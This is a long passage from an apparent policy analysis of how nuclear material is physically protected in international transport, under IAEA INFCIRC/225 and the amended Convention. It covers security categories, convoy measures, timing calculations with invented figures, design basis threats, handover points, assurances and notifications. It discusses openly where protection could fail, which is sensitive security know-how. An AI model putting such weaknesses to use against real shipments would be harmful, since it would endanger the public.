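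Several precautions also apply to every category, as far as practicable. Shippers should keep the journey short, limit the number of transfers between vehicles, vary times and routes, and avoid areas with natural disasters, civil disorder or a known threat. The authorities should check the trustworthiness of the people involved, in proportion to the category. A State can relax some requirements for small loads. For example, a delivery driver with a Category III package among other parcels may leave the locked van briefly to make another delivery.

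Category II shipments require a transport security plan that sets out the route, stopping places, handover arrangements, the people authorised to take delivery, reporting procedures, and what to do after an accident or attack. The shipper or carrier writes the plan, and the competent authority approves it or sends it back. The authority may ask for an exercise at a weak point, such as a transfer from lorry to train. One plan may cover a series of similar shipments. If the carrier cannot follow the plan on the day, it must add compensating measures at once and, if necessary, postpone the trip.

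A Category II load should be under continuous surveillance during the journey, and the IAEA encourages using guards for this. Cameras and motion detectors can assist them. The conveyance, any guards and the response forces should be in continual voice contact. Under the guide, States should also consider satellite tracking, intrusion alarms and duress alarms, which a driver under threat can set off.

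Guards and a transport control centre are standard for Category I shipments. The centre tracks the shipment's position and condition, communicates with the convoy, and alerts the response forces if something happens. Its staff must be qualified and trustworthy, and it needs access control, alarms, emergency power and protection against attack. One named person in the convoy reports to the centre frequently, and always on arrival and at each stopover or handover. The guide recommends several communication systems that use different equipment, frequencies and technologies, so the convoy can still communicate if one network has no coverage.

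As a last step before a Category I shipment departs, the competent authority must authorise the departure, even if it has already approved the plan. That approval may be months old, and since then a bridge may have closed or the intelligence services may have heard of a new threat. Officials therefore review the current threat and, where appropriate, have the route surveyed before they let the convoy leave. The shipper should also confirm that the tracking and communications equipment works.

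The gap between the treaty and the recommendations is largest for Category II. Annex I sets the same transport requirements for Category II as for Category III, whereas the fifth revision recommends an approved plan, continuous surveillance, built-in delay and a response force for Category II. Under the Convention alone, even a ten-tonne load of HALEU could therefore cross several countries with only prior arrangements and an agreed handover.

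### Detection, delay and response

All these measures are meant to help guards or response forces reach the thieves before they leave with the material. The guide lists five functions of a protection system. Visible guards and strong vehicles deter some people from attempting theft. If an attack begins, someone or something must detect it, staff must assess whether the alarm is real, barriers must delay the attackers, and a force must respond.

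The last four functions can be written as a simple comparison of times. Protection holds if:

time the barriers still hold after the alarm > time to assess the alarm and call for help + time for the response force to arrive

Suppose that the barriers on a lorry, from the locked cab to the fastenings on the packages, would delay thieves for 20 minutes. An alarm sounds after 1 minute, and the control centre takes 2 minutes to confirm the attack and call the response force. The force arrives 12 minutes after the call, at minute 15, which is five minutes before the thieves could leave with the packages. The following table changes one condition at a time. All the figures are invented.

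| Situation | Barrier time left at the alarm | Time to assess and call | Travel time of response force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal case | 19 min | 2 min | 12 min | Holds, with 5 min to spare |
| Alarm after 9 minutes | 11 min | 2 min | 12 min | Fails by 3 min |
| Poor radio contact | 19 min | 10 min | 12 min | Fails by 3 min |
| Remote road | 19 min | 2 min | 25 min | Fails by 8 min |
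| Remote road, response force 5 minutes behind the convoy | 19 min | 2 min | 5 min | Holds, with 12 min to spare |

The second row has the same barriers and responders as the first, but protection fails because the thieves spent 9 minutes getting through barriers before anyone detected them. Barriers help in this calculation only if they still delay the thieves after the alarm, so locks have to be combined with surveillance and alarms. A seal raises no alarm. It shows that someone may have opened a package only when a person next inspects it, so the guide warns against treating seals as a substitute for intrusion detection.

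The guide recommends a control centre and redundant communication channels because a minute lost in reaching the police helps attackers as much as a lock that takes them a minute less to break. For long routes, it recommends that response forces follow the convoy at a reasonable distance wherever local forces could not arrive in time, as in the last row.

Detection is also uncertain, so the guide recommends several independent measures for each function. If an alarm in the cargo compartment detects 90% of intrusions and a guard would notice 80%, both would miss only 2% (0.1 × 0.2). This holds only if the two measures do not share a cause of failure, such as the same power supply. Such calculations also need cautious inputs. If the 12 minutes were an average and the barriers delayed attackers for only that long, the response force would arrive too late about half the time.

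If guards travelling with the load can defeat the attackers, the response travel time is zero. Weaker guards can still report the attack at once and may delay the attackers. For this reason, the IAEA's guide treats guards and barriers as partial substitutes. Where a State limits the size or arms of the guard force, the conveyance itself should resist attack until the response force arrives.

Responders have less time to stop sabotage than theft, because a saboteur only has to reach the material and doesn't need to escape with it. If unloading and driving away took the last 7 of the 20 minutes, a saboteur would need only 13. With an alarm after 1 minute, responders would have 12 minutes left, and a force that needs 14 in total would be 2 minutes late. A load that the State considers a target for sabotage may therefore need thicker packages or closer responders, even if its protection against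 theft is good enough.

If the response force arrives too late to stop a theft, the aim becomes recovering the material, which is the second objective of physical protection. A carrier who suspects that a package is missing should start a search immediately and notify the competent authority. The State should have plans that assign the search to particular agencies, and should exercise those plans regularly.

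### The design basis threat

The example assumed that the barriers would last 20 minutes, but that figure depends on the attackers. A door that holds for 20 minutes against four people with hand tools might hold for 8 against a larger group with better equipment. Responders who arrive on time can still fail if the attackers outnumber and outgun them. Planners therefore have to decide in advance which adversary to plan for.

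The design basis threat describes the adversaries that the protection system must be able to defeat, including their number, training, weapons and tools, and whether an employee helps them. The State derives it from a threat assessment by its intelligence services, police and armed forces. Because the likelihood of an attack is hard to estimate, planners sometimes assume that one will happen and assess only whether the system would defeat it. The guide suggests that a State may issue a design basis threat specifically for the theft of Category I material in transport, and perhaps another for sabotage.

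The guide describes three ways a State can use the threat assessment. Under the prescriptive approach, the State lists the measures every shipper must follow. Under the performance based approach, it gives the shipper the design basis threat, and the shipper must prove in a vulnerability assessment that its proposed measures would defeat that threat. The combined approach uses both. In one of the guide's examples, a State uses only the prescriptive approach for Category III, lets shippers of Category II follow either the prescriptive or the combined approach, and requires the performance based approach for Category I.

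Prescribed measures are easier to apply and inspect. A police officer can see whether an escort vehicle is behind the lorry, and the State does not have to share secret intelligence with a haulage company. However, attackers on a remote road can still overcome a fully compliant convoy before help arrives. The performance-based approach would reveal that problem, but it needs expert staff on both sides and a shipper that can keep the design basis threat secret. For Category I material, the best option seems to be a fixed list of minimum measures plus an assessment of the particular route.

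An adversary may also have help from inside the convoy. This is one reason for the trustworthiness checks, and it is why the guide suggests at least two people in each vehicle, so that each can notice and respond if the other does something unauthorised. For heavy Category I packages on open vehicles, the guide also recommends locks that need two different keys, held by different people.

When the threat assessment changes, the State should first require short-term compensating measures and then revise the design basis threat, because threats can change faster than the document can be updated. If the new information concerns nuclear transport in particular, the competent authority should consider postponing or cancelling the shipment.

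Each State sets its own design basis threat and normally keeps it secret. Two States on the same route can therefore both follow INFCIRC/225 and plan for very different attackers. The shipping State may be unable to learn how large the difference is unless the other government tells it.

### Armed guards

Neither the Convention nor the fifth revision makes armed guards compulsory. The Convention requires escorts for Category I but does not mention weapons. The fifth revision recommends that guards accompany every Category I shipment, and States are "encouraged to use armed guards to the extent that laws and regulations permit". For Category II, it encourages armed guards only where the State's threat assessment justifies them.

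If the guards are unarmed, other measures should compensate. For Category II material, these are additional monitoring and delay features. For Category I, the recommendations give as examples extra barriers on the outside of the conveyance or in the cargo area, and non-lethal agents that incapacitate attackers.

The wording is cautious mainly because gun laws differ. Some countries do not let private security guards carry firearms, and almost everywhere foreign guards need the host government's permission. A transport company probably cannot get that permission by itself, so the guide recommends that governments make written agreements well before the shipment. If the international recommendation had required armed guards without exception, some States would have had to break or change their own laws to follow it, and they could have refused to agree to the text. Safety is also a reasonable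 concern, because a gunfight beside a container of plutonium might release some of it.

Under the recommendations, response forces are armed by definition, so every Category I and II shipment should have armed people assigned to it. It is an open question whether they travel with the cargo or arrive later.

This can leave protection uneven along a single route. Armed guards might accompany a convoy to the border and hand over to unarmed ones on the other side. A competent gang would choose the weaker stretch, so the whole route is only as well protected as its weakest point. Giving INFCIRC/225 legal force, as some bilateral agreements described by Everton and colleagues do, would not solve this, because the document only encourages the use of armed guards where the law permits.

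The argument for the present text is that it aims for equal results by different means. On the remote road in the example, protection fell 8 minutes short. Armed guards could close that gap, but so could barriers that last more than 8 minutes longer, or a response force that follows the convoy. Barriers also have a practical advantage over weapons in international transport, because a strong freight container can cross a border without a firearms permit and protects the load equally on both sides.

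This defence is convincing for a road near a police or military base, where a few extra minutes of delay are enough. It is much weaker at sea, where the nearest warship may be a day away. No container will hold that long, and guards who cannot fight off an attack can only report it. For comparable protection at sea, states that rely on unarmed guards would need an armed escort ship or another force close by. The other weakness is that the guidance has no measure of how much extra delay makes up for the lack of an armed guard. Each competent authority judges that for itself, against its own design basis threat.

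### Rules for each means of transport

The general tiers apply to all transport. Further rules address the risks of travel by road, rail, sea or air. Some of these rules are in the fifth revision, and others are only in the IAEA's guide, which carries less weight.

| Means of transport | Categories I and II | Added for Category I |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Vehicle under exclusive use | Preferably a vehicle built to resist attack, with a device to disable it; a guard or crew member as well as the driver; at least one separate vehicle with guards |
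| Rail | Enclosed, locked wagon or container under exclusive use | Wagon built to resist attack; guards who travel close to it and can contact the train driver; as few stops as possible |
| Water | Locked and sealed compartment or container; no inland waterways where practicable | Dedicated ship, built or modified to resist attack, with no cargo except nuclear material |
| Air | Cargo aircraft; locked and sealed compartment or container | No other cargo on the aircraft |

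Exclusive use means that a single shipper has the whole vehicle or container and controls its loading and unloading. This removes the need to stop and open the doors for other customers' deliveries. A dedicated ship, or an aircraft carrying no other cargo, applies the same idea more strictly and also leaves fewer strangers with a legitimate reason to be on board.

The guide applies the time comparison to the device that disables a Category I lorry. One person in the cab should be able to immobilise the lorry within seconds, and skilled technicians should then need longer to get it moving again than the response force needs to arrive. Threatening the driver should not help attackers restart it. The device must also be safe for the crew and the public. The guide also recommends considering a reconnaissance vehicle to travel ahead of the convoy and identifying safe places along the route for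 emergencies.

For sea transport, the guide treats a ship carrying Category I material much like a small nuclear facility. Guards search the dockside, the neighbouring compartments, the whole ship and the underwater hull before loading. The bridge, engine room and communications areas stay locked throughout the voyage. Guards direct any defence from a hardened control room, if possible near the ship's centre line, where other compartments shield it. They may travel on the ship, an accompanying ship, or both. Ships should avoid ports of call.

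The aviation security rules in Annex 17 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation apply to air transport of every category of nuclear material. Loaders should also arrange the cargo so that the material can stay on board at stopovers. Flying shortens the time outside a protected site from weeks to hours, but a transfer at an airport still needs its own protection.

### Stops and storage along the way

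A parked load gives an attacker a fixed place to plan for, but it is also easier to surround with guards. The general rule in the fifth revision is that storage along the way should be as secure as storage of the same category at a nuclear facility. The levels in the right-hand column of the Annex I table are the legal minimum for this storage, at least during international transport.

For Category I and II road shipments, the competent authority should approve any planned storage as part of the security plan. The guide suggests using a temporary protected area with restricted access and guards, or an existing protected area at a nuclear site or military base. If the lorry stops overnight, the crew should immobilise it, and guards should watch it or lock it in a secure building. Trains should wait in a guarded siding or yard, and ships in a secure port facility.

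Unplanned stops are harder, because the lorry can break down far from any such place. If the stop is long, the convoy should apply the storage measures for the category "to the extent practicable". For a Category I load at the roadside, this mainly means that the guards already there set up a perimeter, report to the control centre and wait for help. The escort therefore has to be strong enough for the worst place on the route where the lorry could break down.

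### The invented shipment as a Category I load

In State A, the shipper submits a security plan for the road journey and the voyage. The competent authority checks it against the design basis threat, or against the State's list of prescribed measures, and approves it once any changes are made. Shortly before departure, the shipper tests the tracking and radio equipment, guards search the lorry, and the authority gives final authorisation.

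The 4 kg of material should then leave in a lorry built to resist attack, with a driver and a guard in the cab and at least one vehicle of guards behind it. With two people in each vehicle, the smallest convoy has four people. A reconnaissance vehicle would bring this to six, and the threat may require many more. The control centre tracks the convoy to the harbour and keeps the response forces informed. Ideally, the lorry goes directly to the ship's side when the ship is ready to load. If the ship is late, the load has to wait in a protected area with guards, as Annex I also requires for Category I.

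The sea leg is much more expensive relative to the size of the load. The fifth revision recommends a dedicated ship for any Category I quantity, and the hypothetical load weighs a few kilograms, not counting its packaging and the other uranium in it. The ship could carry other nuclear material but not ordinary freight. Shippers therefore have a reason to collect more material for each voyage, which reduces the number of journeys but makes a successful attack on any of them more serious.

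A shipper might also propose two voyages, one for the plutonium and one for the uranium. Each load would be in Category II, where guards on board should be considered but there is no recommendation to use a dedicated ship. The IAEA's guide discusses a similar choice between one Category II shipment and several in Category III, and warns against compromising security for operational convenience. It leaves the regulator to weigh the threat, the resources available if several incidents happen at once, and the amount of material in transit. If the two loads together made up a Category I quantity, a cautious regulator would at least require the second to wait until the first had arrived, and could require Category I measures for both.

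The planned call at State T's port conflicts with the guide's advice to avoid ports of call. State A's competent authority should ask why the stop is necessary and whether the ship could carry enough fuel to sail directly to State B. The Convention does not prohibit the call. If it goes ahead, the ship should berth in a secure port facility, and the load should stay on board under constant surveillance. Guards from State A or State F may need to lock their weapons away in port or obtain State T's permission to keep them. If State T's police provide the armed protection instead, the governments have to agree on this before the ship sails.

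In State B, the material leaves the ship and continues by road to the receiver. The recommended measures are the same as in State A: a strong lorry, guards in a separate vehicle, a control centre and a response force. But the lorry is a different one, so the only barriers that have travelled the whole way are those in the packages and the freight container. If State A has doubts about the escort in State B, its regulator can reasonably insist that most of the delay be built into the container before departure.

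## State responsibility, handover and assurances

State A's regulator can demand a stronger container because the load is still in State A and needs its permission to leave. After the ship sails, State A has no police near the cargo and must rely on other governments. Articles 3 and 4 of the amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* and paragraphs 3.3 to 3.7 of the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 determine which government protects the load at each point and what the others must promise before it departs.

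### Territory and flag

Article 3 requires each party to take steps to protect nuclear material in international transport at the Annex I levels "as far as practicable". The duty covers material within the party's territory. It also covers material on board a ship or aircraft under its jurisdiction, but only while the ship or aircraft is "engaged in the transport to or from that State".

A State's territory includes its ports and its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. On the high seas, a ship is generally under the sole jurisdiction of its flag State, the country where it is registered. The country of registration has a similar role for aircraft in international airspace. Many owners register their ships in countries they have little other connection to, so the flag State may have no interest in the cargo.

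State F registered the ship carrying the hypothetical shipment, but it is neither the sender nor the receiver.

| Stage | State with authority over the load | Duty under article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Road and harbour in State A | State A | State A must provide the Annex I levels |
| High seas | State F | None, because the ship sails neither to nor from State F |
| Port call in State T | State T | State T must provide the Annex I levels |
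| Harbour and road in State B | State B | None, because State B is not a party |

Article 3 therefore covers the load on the way to the ship and during the port call, but not on the high seas or in the destination State. It gives State F no duty, although State F is a party and the only State with general authority over the ship at sea. Governments may have wanted to spare countries with large ship registers a duty to protect cargo whose only link to them is the ship's flag.

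The 2005 Amendment partly closes the gap. Article 2A requires a party to maintain a physical protection regime for nuclear material "under its jurisdiction", which seems to include cargo on a State F ship on the high seas. However, the regime need only be "appropriate" and does not have to meet the Annex I levels. Article 2A also binds only parties to the Amendment, so State F has no duty at sea if it is one of the 27 parties that have accepted only the 1979 text.

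State A's regulator could solve the problem by requiring a ship registered in State A. Article 3 would then apply on the high seas, because the ship would be carrying the load from its own flag State. State A's law would also apply on board, including its law on guards and firearms. The requirement would reduce the choice of ships, which is already limited for Category I material because the fifth revision recommends a dedicated ship.

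Inside each State, the government decides which company carries out the measures. According to the IAEA's 2015 guide on transport, a State may hold the shipper responsible for either moving the load itself or directing the carrier's security, or it may authorise carriers to protect loads with their own systems. The State should also assign responsibility for the armed response, which may involve several levels of government. For example, a national regulator may license the convoy, while a provincial police force would have to come to its aid.

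### Where responsibility passes

Under Principle B, the exporting State stays responsible until another State properly takes over, while Principle A makes each State entirely responsible for protection on its own territory. The two principles are compatible if "responsibility" has a different meaning in each. While the ship is in State T's port, State T has to supply the fences and police. State A, the exporting State, has to make sure before the shipment leaves that State T has agreed to do so.

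According to the guide, responsibility for land shipments should transfer at the border. For air shipments, it should normally transfer where crews load or unload the material, whatever the aircraft's nationality, although the governments can agree otherwise. Sea transport has no standard transfer point, and the guide recommends only that the governments define one clearly. They should also define who is responsible while a ship passes through another State's territorial waters.

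States A and B could agree to transfer responsibility at any of several points. If it passed when the ship left State A, State B would be responsible for weeks for cargo on a ship over which it had no authority. A transfer at the edge of State B's territorial sea would match the legal boundary, but nobody would be there to check the cargo. The quay in State B seems the best choice, because officials and companies from both sides can inspect the locks and seals together and sign for the load.

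If the states agree to hand over responsibility at the quay, State A is still responsible while the ship is in State B's territorial sea. The ship might anchor there for two days if the berth is occupied. But only State B's forces may lawfully use force there without permission. The agreement should therefore make State B responsible for armed response as soon as the ship enters its territorial sea, even though the formal handover comes later.

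The companies also have their own handover under Annex I. Their contract might place it at the receiver's gate, while the governments place theirs at the quay. Both arrangements can be valid, but a driver who finds a broken seal between the two places may then have to report to a company in one country and a regulator in another. Using the same place for both handovers is simpler.

For Category I shipments, the guide recommends a written agreement between the States concerned that defines who plans the response to an attack and which forces are available. For Category II, a written agreement is optional, but the shipping and receiving States should arrange how they will tell each other that the load is intact. For Category III, the shipper or carrier finds out what the States along the route require.

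An agreement can name only the States that the planners expect to be involved. If engine trouble forces the ship into a port in a country that nobody has consulted, that country has a duty under article 3 only if it is a party. The planners can reduce this risk by choosing possible ports of refuge and contacting their governments beforehand.

### When a party needs assurances

Article 3 cannot oblige a State outside the Convention to protect nuclear material. Article 4 addresses this indirectly by restricting what parties may do. A party may not export nuclear material, or authorise its export, unless it "has received assurances" that the material will be protected at the Annex I levels throughout the international transport. This applies to every export, even if the buyer is also a party.

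The rules for imports and transit are narrower. A party needs assurances for an import only if the material comes from a non-party, and for transit only if both the exporting and importing States are non-parties. For transit, it needs them only "as far as practicable".

| Exporting State | Importing State | Who needs assurances | Duty of a transit State that is a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | The exporter, or the importer if both agree | None under article 4 |
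| Party | Non-party | The exporter | None under article 4 |
| Non-party | Party | The importer | None under article 4 |
| Non-party | Non-party | Neither | Assurances, as far as practicable |

As the table shows, if at least one end of the route is in a State party, that State checks the whole journey. A second check by the other end or a transit State would only duplicate it. When neither end is in a State party, transit States are the last safeguard. Their duty is probably weaker because they have less influence over the arrangements. A port official, for example, may have only the shipping papers and a short time before the ship arrives.

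In the invented shipment, State A is a party and State B is not, so the second row applies. State A needs assurances for the entire route, from its shipper's gate to the receiver's gate in State B. It cannot pass this duty to State B, because paragraph 6 of article 4 allows a transfer only to an importing State that is a party. State T has no duty to collect assurances, but under article 3 it must still protect the load while the ship is in port.

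If State B were a party and State A were not, the duty would fall on State B instead. It would have to obtain assurances about State A's roads and harbour, where it has no authority, as well as the sea voyage. State B should do this before the ship sails, because refusing the load on arrival would leave plutonium on a ship off its coast, or in a harbour, with no agreed destination.

If both were parties, State A would need the assurances but could agree to let State B collect them. This makes sense when the buyer charters the ship and organises the route. The drawback is that State B would be both giving and collecting the assurance about its own roads.

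If neither were a party, only State T would have a duty under article 4. Article 4 defines transit as passage by land or internal waterways, or through airports or seaports, so it does not cover a ship that crosses State T's territorial sea without calling at a port or an aircraft that flies over without landing. If the ship skipped the port call, as the IAEA recommends to protect against attack, nobody would need assurances for the load, including the flag State, even if it were a party.

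Article 4 also does not specify what level of protection the assurances must cover for a mixed load. If State B counted the hypothetical load as two Category II quantities, it could keep a promise to apply the Annex I levels without sending a guard. State A should therefore ask for an assurance that names Category I, not just the annex.

### What counts as an assurance

The Convention does not define an assurance, name who must give it or require it in writing. The fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 is more specific. As the IAEA's guide summarises it, a shipping State can satisfy itself about the other States on a route in four ways:

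- by checking that they are parties to the Convention;
- by concluding formal agreements with them on physical protection;
- by obtaining formal declarations that they will follow internationally accepted guidelines;
- by making sure that licences or authorisations with suitable protection conditions are in place.

Membership is the easiest to check, since the list of parties is public. But it includes no statement about any particular shipment, and it is debatable whether it is enough for article 4. If membership always counted as an assurance, the rule on exports would have no effect between parties, yet the rule explicitly covers exports between them. On the other hand, a party is already legally bound to provide the Annex I levels of protection on its territory, and it is hard to see what a letter repeating this would add.

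Checking whether a state is a party to the treaty works well for State T, because article 3 applies in its port. It does not work for State F, which is a party, because article 3 does not apply to State F on this voyage. An exporter that checked only the list of parties could wrongly conclude that the treaty protects the load on the high seas.

State A therefore needs something more from State F. If State F licenses nuclear cargo on its ships, the best solution may be a licence with conditions on guards, locked holds and reporting. A licence binds the company, and the regulator can withdraw it or impose penalties if the company breaks the conditions. It covers little of what the government itself will do in an emergency, such as sending a warship, so State A would need an agreement or a declaration for that.

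State B cannot offer membership as an assurance, and the guide recommends a written agreement for a Category I load even when a state can. The agreement could set a higher standard than Annex I, such as the measures in the fifth revision. A declaration would be quicker to obtain but harder to enforce, and a promise to follow "internationally accepted guidelines" would be vague unless it named the document and the category.

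### How supply agreements make INFCIRC/225 binding

Many importing countries have already made promises of this kind in long-term agreements with their suppliers. Everton and colleagues explain that all of Australia's uranium supply agreements require both sides to apply the recommendations in INFCIRC/225 to the material they cover. The United States and Canada have similar clauses in their agreements. These clauses turn the recommendations into obligations that the importer owes to the supplier.

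Most such agreements name INFCIRC/225 as the standard. Some also let the supplier discuss or observe how the other side meets it. The reprocessing arrangements that accompany the nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and India allow the two sides to hold consultation visits at listed plants. Visitors may observe the perimeter of the protected area and its access control points, visit the central alarm station, and complete a confidential joint report. Because these visits cover fixed plants, they would reveal much less about convoy security.

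American law makes a similar promise a condition of export. The licensing criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) require adequate physical security for the exported material and for any special nuclear material, such as plutonium, that the importer produces with it. As of July 2026, *Physical security standards* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires protection in the recipient country to be "at least comparable" to the fifth revision.

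Before the NRC can judge a recipient country's physical protection adequate, that country's government must give written assurances to an American government department. The NRC also uses information from visits, exchanges with that government and other sources. It makes one finding for the whole country and keeps it under review, so it does not have to start again with each licence application.

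This goes further than article 4 because the assurance must be in writing and from a government, and the United States does not rely on it alone. The standard is also more demanding than Annex I, particularly for Category II. A country outside the Convention, like State B, could meet it.

The standard assesses recipient countries as a whole, which is a weakness for transport. A country may have well-guarded reactors but poor escorts on the road from the port, and a general finding could hide the difference. The standard also does not address the high seas or countries along the way. For these, the United States still needs the assurances that article 4 requires of protection at the Annex I levels, which the NRC has copied word for word into its own regulations.

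The American conditions also apply after delivery, because the licensing criteria prohibit sending the material on to another country without American approval. If the highly enriched uranium in the invented shipment came from the United States under these terms, State A would need American consent before sending it to State B. The United States could then set conditions for the convoy even though it is not on the route.

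When a rule makes INFCIRC/225 binding, it matters which revision the rule cites. The American standard cites the fifth, published in January 2011. The NRC issued the current section in July 2010 and amended it in July 2014, so the reference to the fifth revision must date from the 2014 amendment, more than three years after the revision was published. When the IAEA publishes the next revision, the American standard will still refer to the fifth until the NRC changes the rule.

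Other agreements refer to INFCIRC/225 as revised from time to time so that the standard keeps up with new threats, but an importer may then acquire duties it never negotiated. For example, Everton and colleagues warned that the fifth revision's caution about lowering the category of irradiated fuel could require significant changes to protection systems and infrastructure.

The use of INFCIRC/225 in contracts has also influenced its content. The drafters of the fifth revision could have moved the detailed measures into lower-level guides to fit the structure of the Nuclear Security Series. According to Everton and colleagues, they kept the detail because the agreements needed a document that defined a standard by itself. A clause requiring a State to follow only general principles would be difficult to enforce.

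### The suppliers' common conditions

If one supplier demanded strong protection and another did not, buyers could buy from the second. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their conditions for nuclear trade, reduces this risk. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*, an older version of the Group's rules, says that material and facilities on an agreed list should be under "effective physical protection". The list also covers reactors and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing.

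The Group describes its work in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Under the Group's guidelines, suppliers should authorise a transfer only after receiving formal assurances from the recipient government, and anyone who later receives the items from that recipient should give the same assurances. The guidelines also apply to exports to the Group's own members. Most members lack a complete fuel cycle and import much of what they need, so they give assurances as well as receive them.

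The Group's guidelines are not legally binding. Each member applies them through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. A buyer with weak protection could therefore still receive a licence if one government judged its protection adequate.

It is also unclear how often suppliers refuse a sale because of poor physical protection. The Group reports that its members have refused few requests from parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that almost all refusals concerned States with nuclear programmes outside IAEA safeguards. This suggests that fear of a government building weapons has stopped far more sales than fear of theft. However, suppliers may have settled their concerns about physical protection before anyone applied for a licence, and such cases would not appear as refusals.

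### Whether assurances are enough

An exporter can rely on a government's assurance if that government is able to protect the shipment and intends to do so. The exporter has more reason to expect protection if others would find out about a failure, because the government would then have something to lose. The argument for assurances depends on all three conditions, which are not equally plausible.

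A state's ability to keep an assurance is easy to overestimate, because the officials who sign it are seldom the people who carry it out. State B's foreign ministry may give an assurance in good faith, but a rural police force has to reach the convoy. In the earlier example of a remote road, the response force arrived 8 minutes too late, and an assurance would not have changed that. State F may have hundreds of ships on its register but no navy to send to their aid.

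State B's ability to protect the shipment also depends on its design basis threat, which the exporter cannot learn from an assurance that refers only to INFCIRC/225. The exporter can learn more from a joint survey of the route or an exercise with the response force.

Intention is usually less of a problem. No government wants thieves to take plutonium on its roads, and State B has paid for the material and needs it. A promise about transport covers only a few weeks, so the exporter doesn't have to worry much about a change of government or policy. Promises about stored material are more exposed to such changes, because a country can rewrite its rules after its partners have come to rely on them. In June 2026, for example, the NRC proposed to replace many of its prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones.

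The two governments may still disagree about money. State B pays for the guards on its roads, but stolen plutonium would also endanger other countries, including State A. State B may therefore choose the cheaper escort even if it sincerely intends to protect the load. Individual officials may also have motives their government doesn't share, so trustworthiness checks matter on both sides of the border.

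The likelihood of discovery is the weakest part of the argument. *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (Bowen, Cottee and colleagues, 2016) lists the lack of a verification mechanism as a challenge in implementing the Convention. An unescorted lorry usually arrives as safely as an escorted one, so a safe arrival doesn't show whether the guards were there. Suppose that thieves attack one shipment in 500 and that State B receives five shipments a year. If only an attack could reveal the missing escort, discovery would take a century on average. The figures are invented, but at any realistic attack rate, experience would be a poor way to discover broken promises.

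An exporter can improve its chances by making arrangements for the particular shipment. The guide recommends that the shipping and receiving States stay in contact about the status of a Category I or II load, which gives State A a reason to ask for reports at set times. State A could also ask for position data from the container or permission to send an observer. These measures would show whether the lorry was on schedule, and an observer could see whether the guards were there.

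For Category III material, an assurance alone seems reasonable, because the measures are close to ordinary commercial practice and a single load is of limited use to a thief. For Category I material, an assurance alone is not enough, and the exporter should at least have a written agreement that names the category and the handover point, recent first-hand knowledge of the route, and contact with the convoy until it arrives.

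Importing countries can object that this amounts to supervision by a foreign government. The Convention partly supports them, because it sets out Principle A and preserves each State's sovereign rights except for the commitments in the text. Article 4 also provides that nothing in that article affects a State's sovereignty over its territory, airspace or territorial sea. The importing State also knows its own roads, police and criminals best, and a visitor who learns how the escort works could pass on information that helps an attacker.

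The sovereignty objection is strong against inspectors with a right to enter without consent, a system governments have not accepted, but it is much weaker against conditions of sale. State B has no right to State A's plutonium, and it can refuse an observer by not buying the material. If it accepts the terms, it is exercising its sovereignty, as it does when it signs any other treaty.

A country whose reactor runs on fuel from a single supplier is less free to refuse that supplier's conditions. If the conditions were too intrusive, the supplier could use physical protection as a pretext for pressure on other matters. Common conditions among suppliers help, because an importer can compare one supplier's demands with what the others consider normal. The supplier can also offer the same access in return by letting the importer's officials observe the convoy in the supplier's territory.

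## Advance notification and confidentiality

State B's officials can observe the convoy in State A only if someone tells them when it leaves, but a thief would also want that information. The rules on nuclear transport therefore require companies and governments to inform certain people about a shipment and keep the details from everyone else.

Advance notification is notice of a shipment before it moves. Companies and governments also send notices when a shipment arrives and after a theft, and they send separate notices to the IAEA's safeguards inspectors. The treaty notices below come from the amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, and the company notices come from the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225.

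| Notice | From and to | Content | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment notice (para. 6.12) | Carrier to receiver | Mode of transport, arrival time, handover point | Early enough for the receiver to prepare | Guards and storage ready on arrival |
| Readiness and receipt (paras. 6.18 and 6.21) | Receiver to shipper or carrier | Readiness to take the load; later, its arrival or non-arrival | Before departure; when the load is due | No waiting at the gate; early discovery of a loss |
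| Transit notice (article 4(5); para. 3.6) | State responsible for assurances to States on the route | Not specified in the Convention | "In advance" | Local protection and response |
| Natural uranium notice (Annex I) | Not specified | Mode of transport, arrival time; later, receipt | Before shipment; on arrival | Early discovery of a loss |
| Theft notice (article 5) | Any party to the States concerned | Theft, or a credible threat of it | As soon as possible | Recovery of the material |
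| Safeguards notice (safeguards agreements) | Exporting State to the IAEA | Material, destination, dates | Normally two weeks before packing | Inspectors can check and seal the material |

### Notices between companies

The carrier's notice gives the receiver time to open a storage facility and post guards. It should name the exact handover point if this comes before the final destination. The receiver then confirms that it can take the load at the expected time, so that a lorry carrying plutonium does not have to wait outside.

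The receiver tells the shipper when the load arrives, and should also report within a reasonable time if it does not. For a Category I convoy this report is a backup, because the control centre should already know that the load is missing. A Category III package may travel without guards or tracking, so the receiver may be the first to notice that it is missing. A receiver that expects the package at noon on Monday can raise the alarm that afternoon, but if it only expects the package "next week", thieves could have several days' start.

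Natural uranium is below all three categories, yet Annex I requires advance notification for shipments of more than 500 kg, unless the uranium is in the form of ore or ore residue. For Categories I to III, the annex relies on "prior arrangements" and does not mention notification by name. The natural uranium rule lists confirmation of receipt among the things the advance notice should specify, which is impossible before the shipment arrives. The sensible reading is that it requires one notice before the shipment and one after.

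The 500 kg contain about 3.5 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the hypothetical shipment does, but a thief would have to enrich the material before using it in a weapon, so guards would be out of proportion to the risk. Comparing what left with what arrived costs almost nothing and reveals missing drums.

### Notices between governments

Under article 4(5), the State responsible for obtaining the assurances must identify the transit States and inform them. In the invented shipment, State A must inform State T, where the ship calls. State A would have to do this even if State T were outside the Convention, because the article refers to "States", not only parties. If State B were a party and had agreed to obtain the assurances, it would have this duty instead of State A.

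The Convention sets no deadline or minimum content for the notice, and State T does not have to reply. The IAEA's 2015 guide, following paragraph 3.6 of the fifth revision, says the shipping State should use the notice to obtain the transit State's cooperation in protecting the load and in responding to an attack on its territory.

The treaty rule works badly when neither the exporter nor the importer is a party. State T then has to collect the assurances itself and inform any other transit States, but the treaty requires no one to inform State T. Its port officials might first learn of the cargo from the ship's papers.

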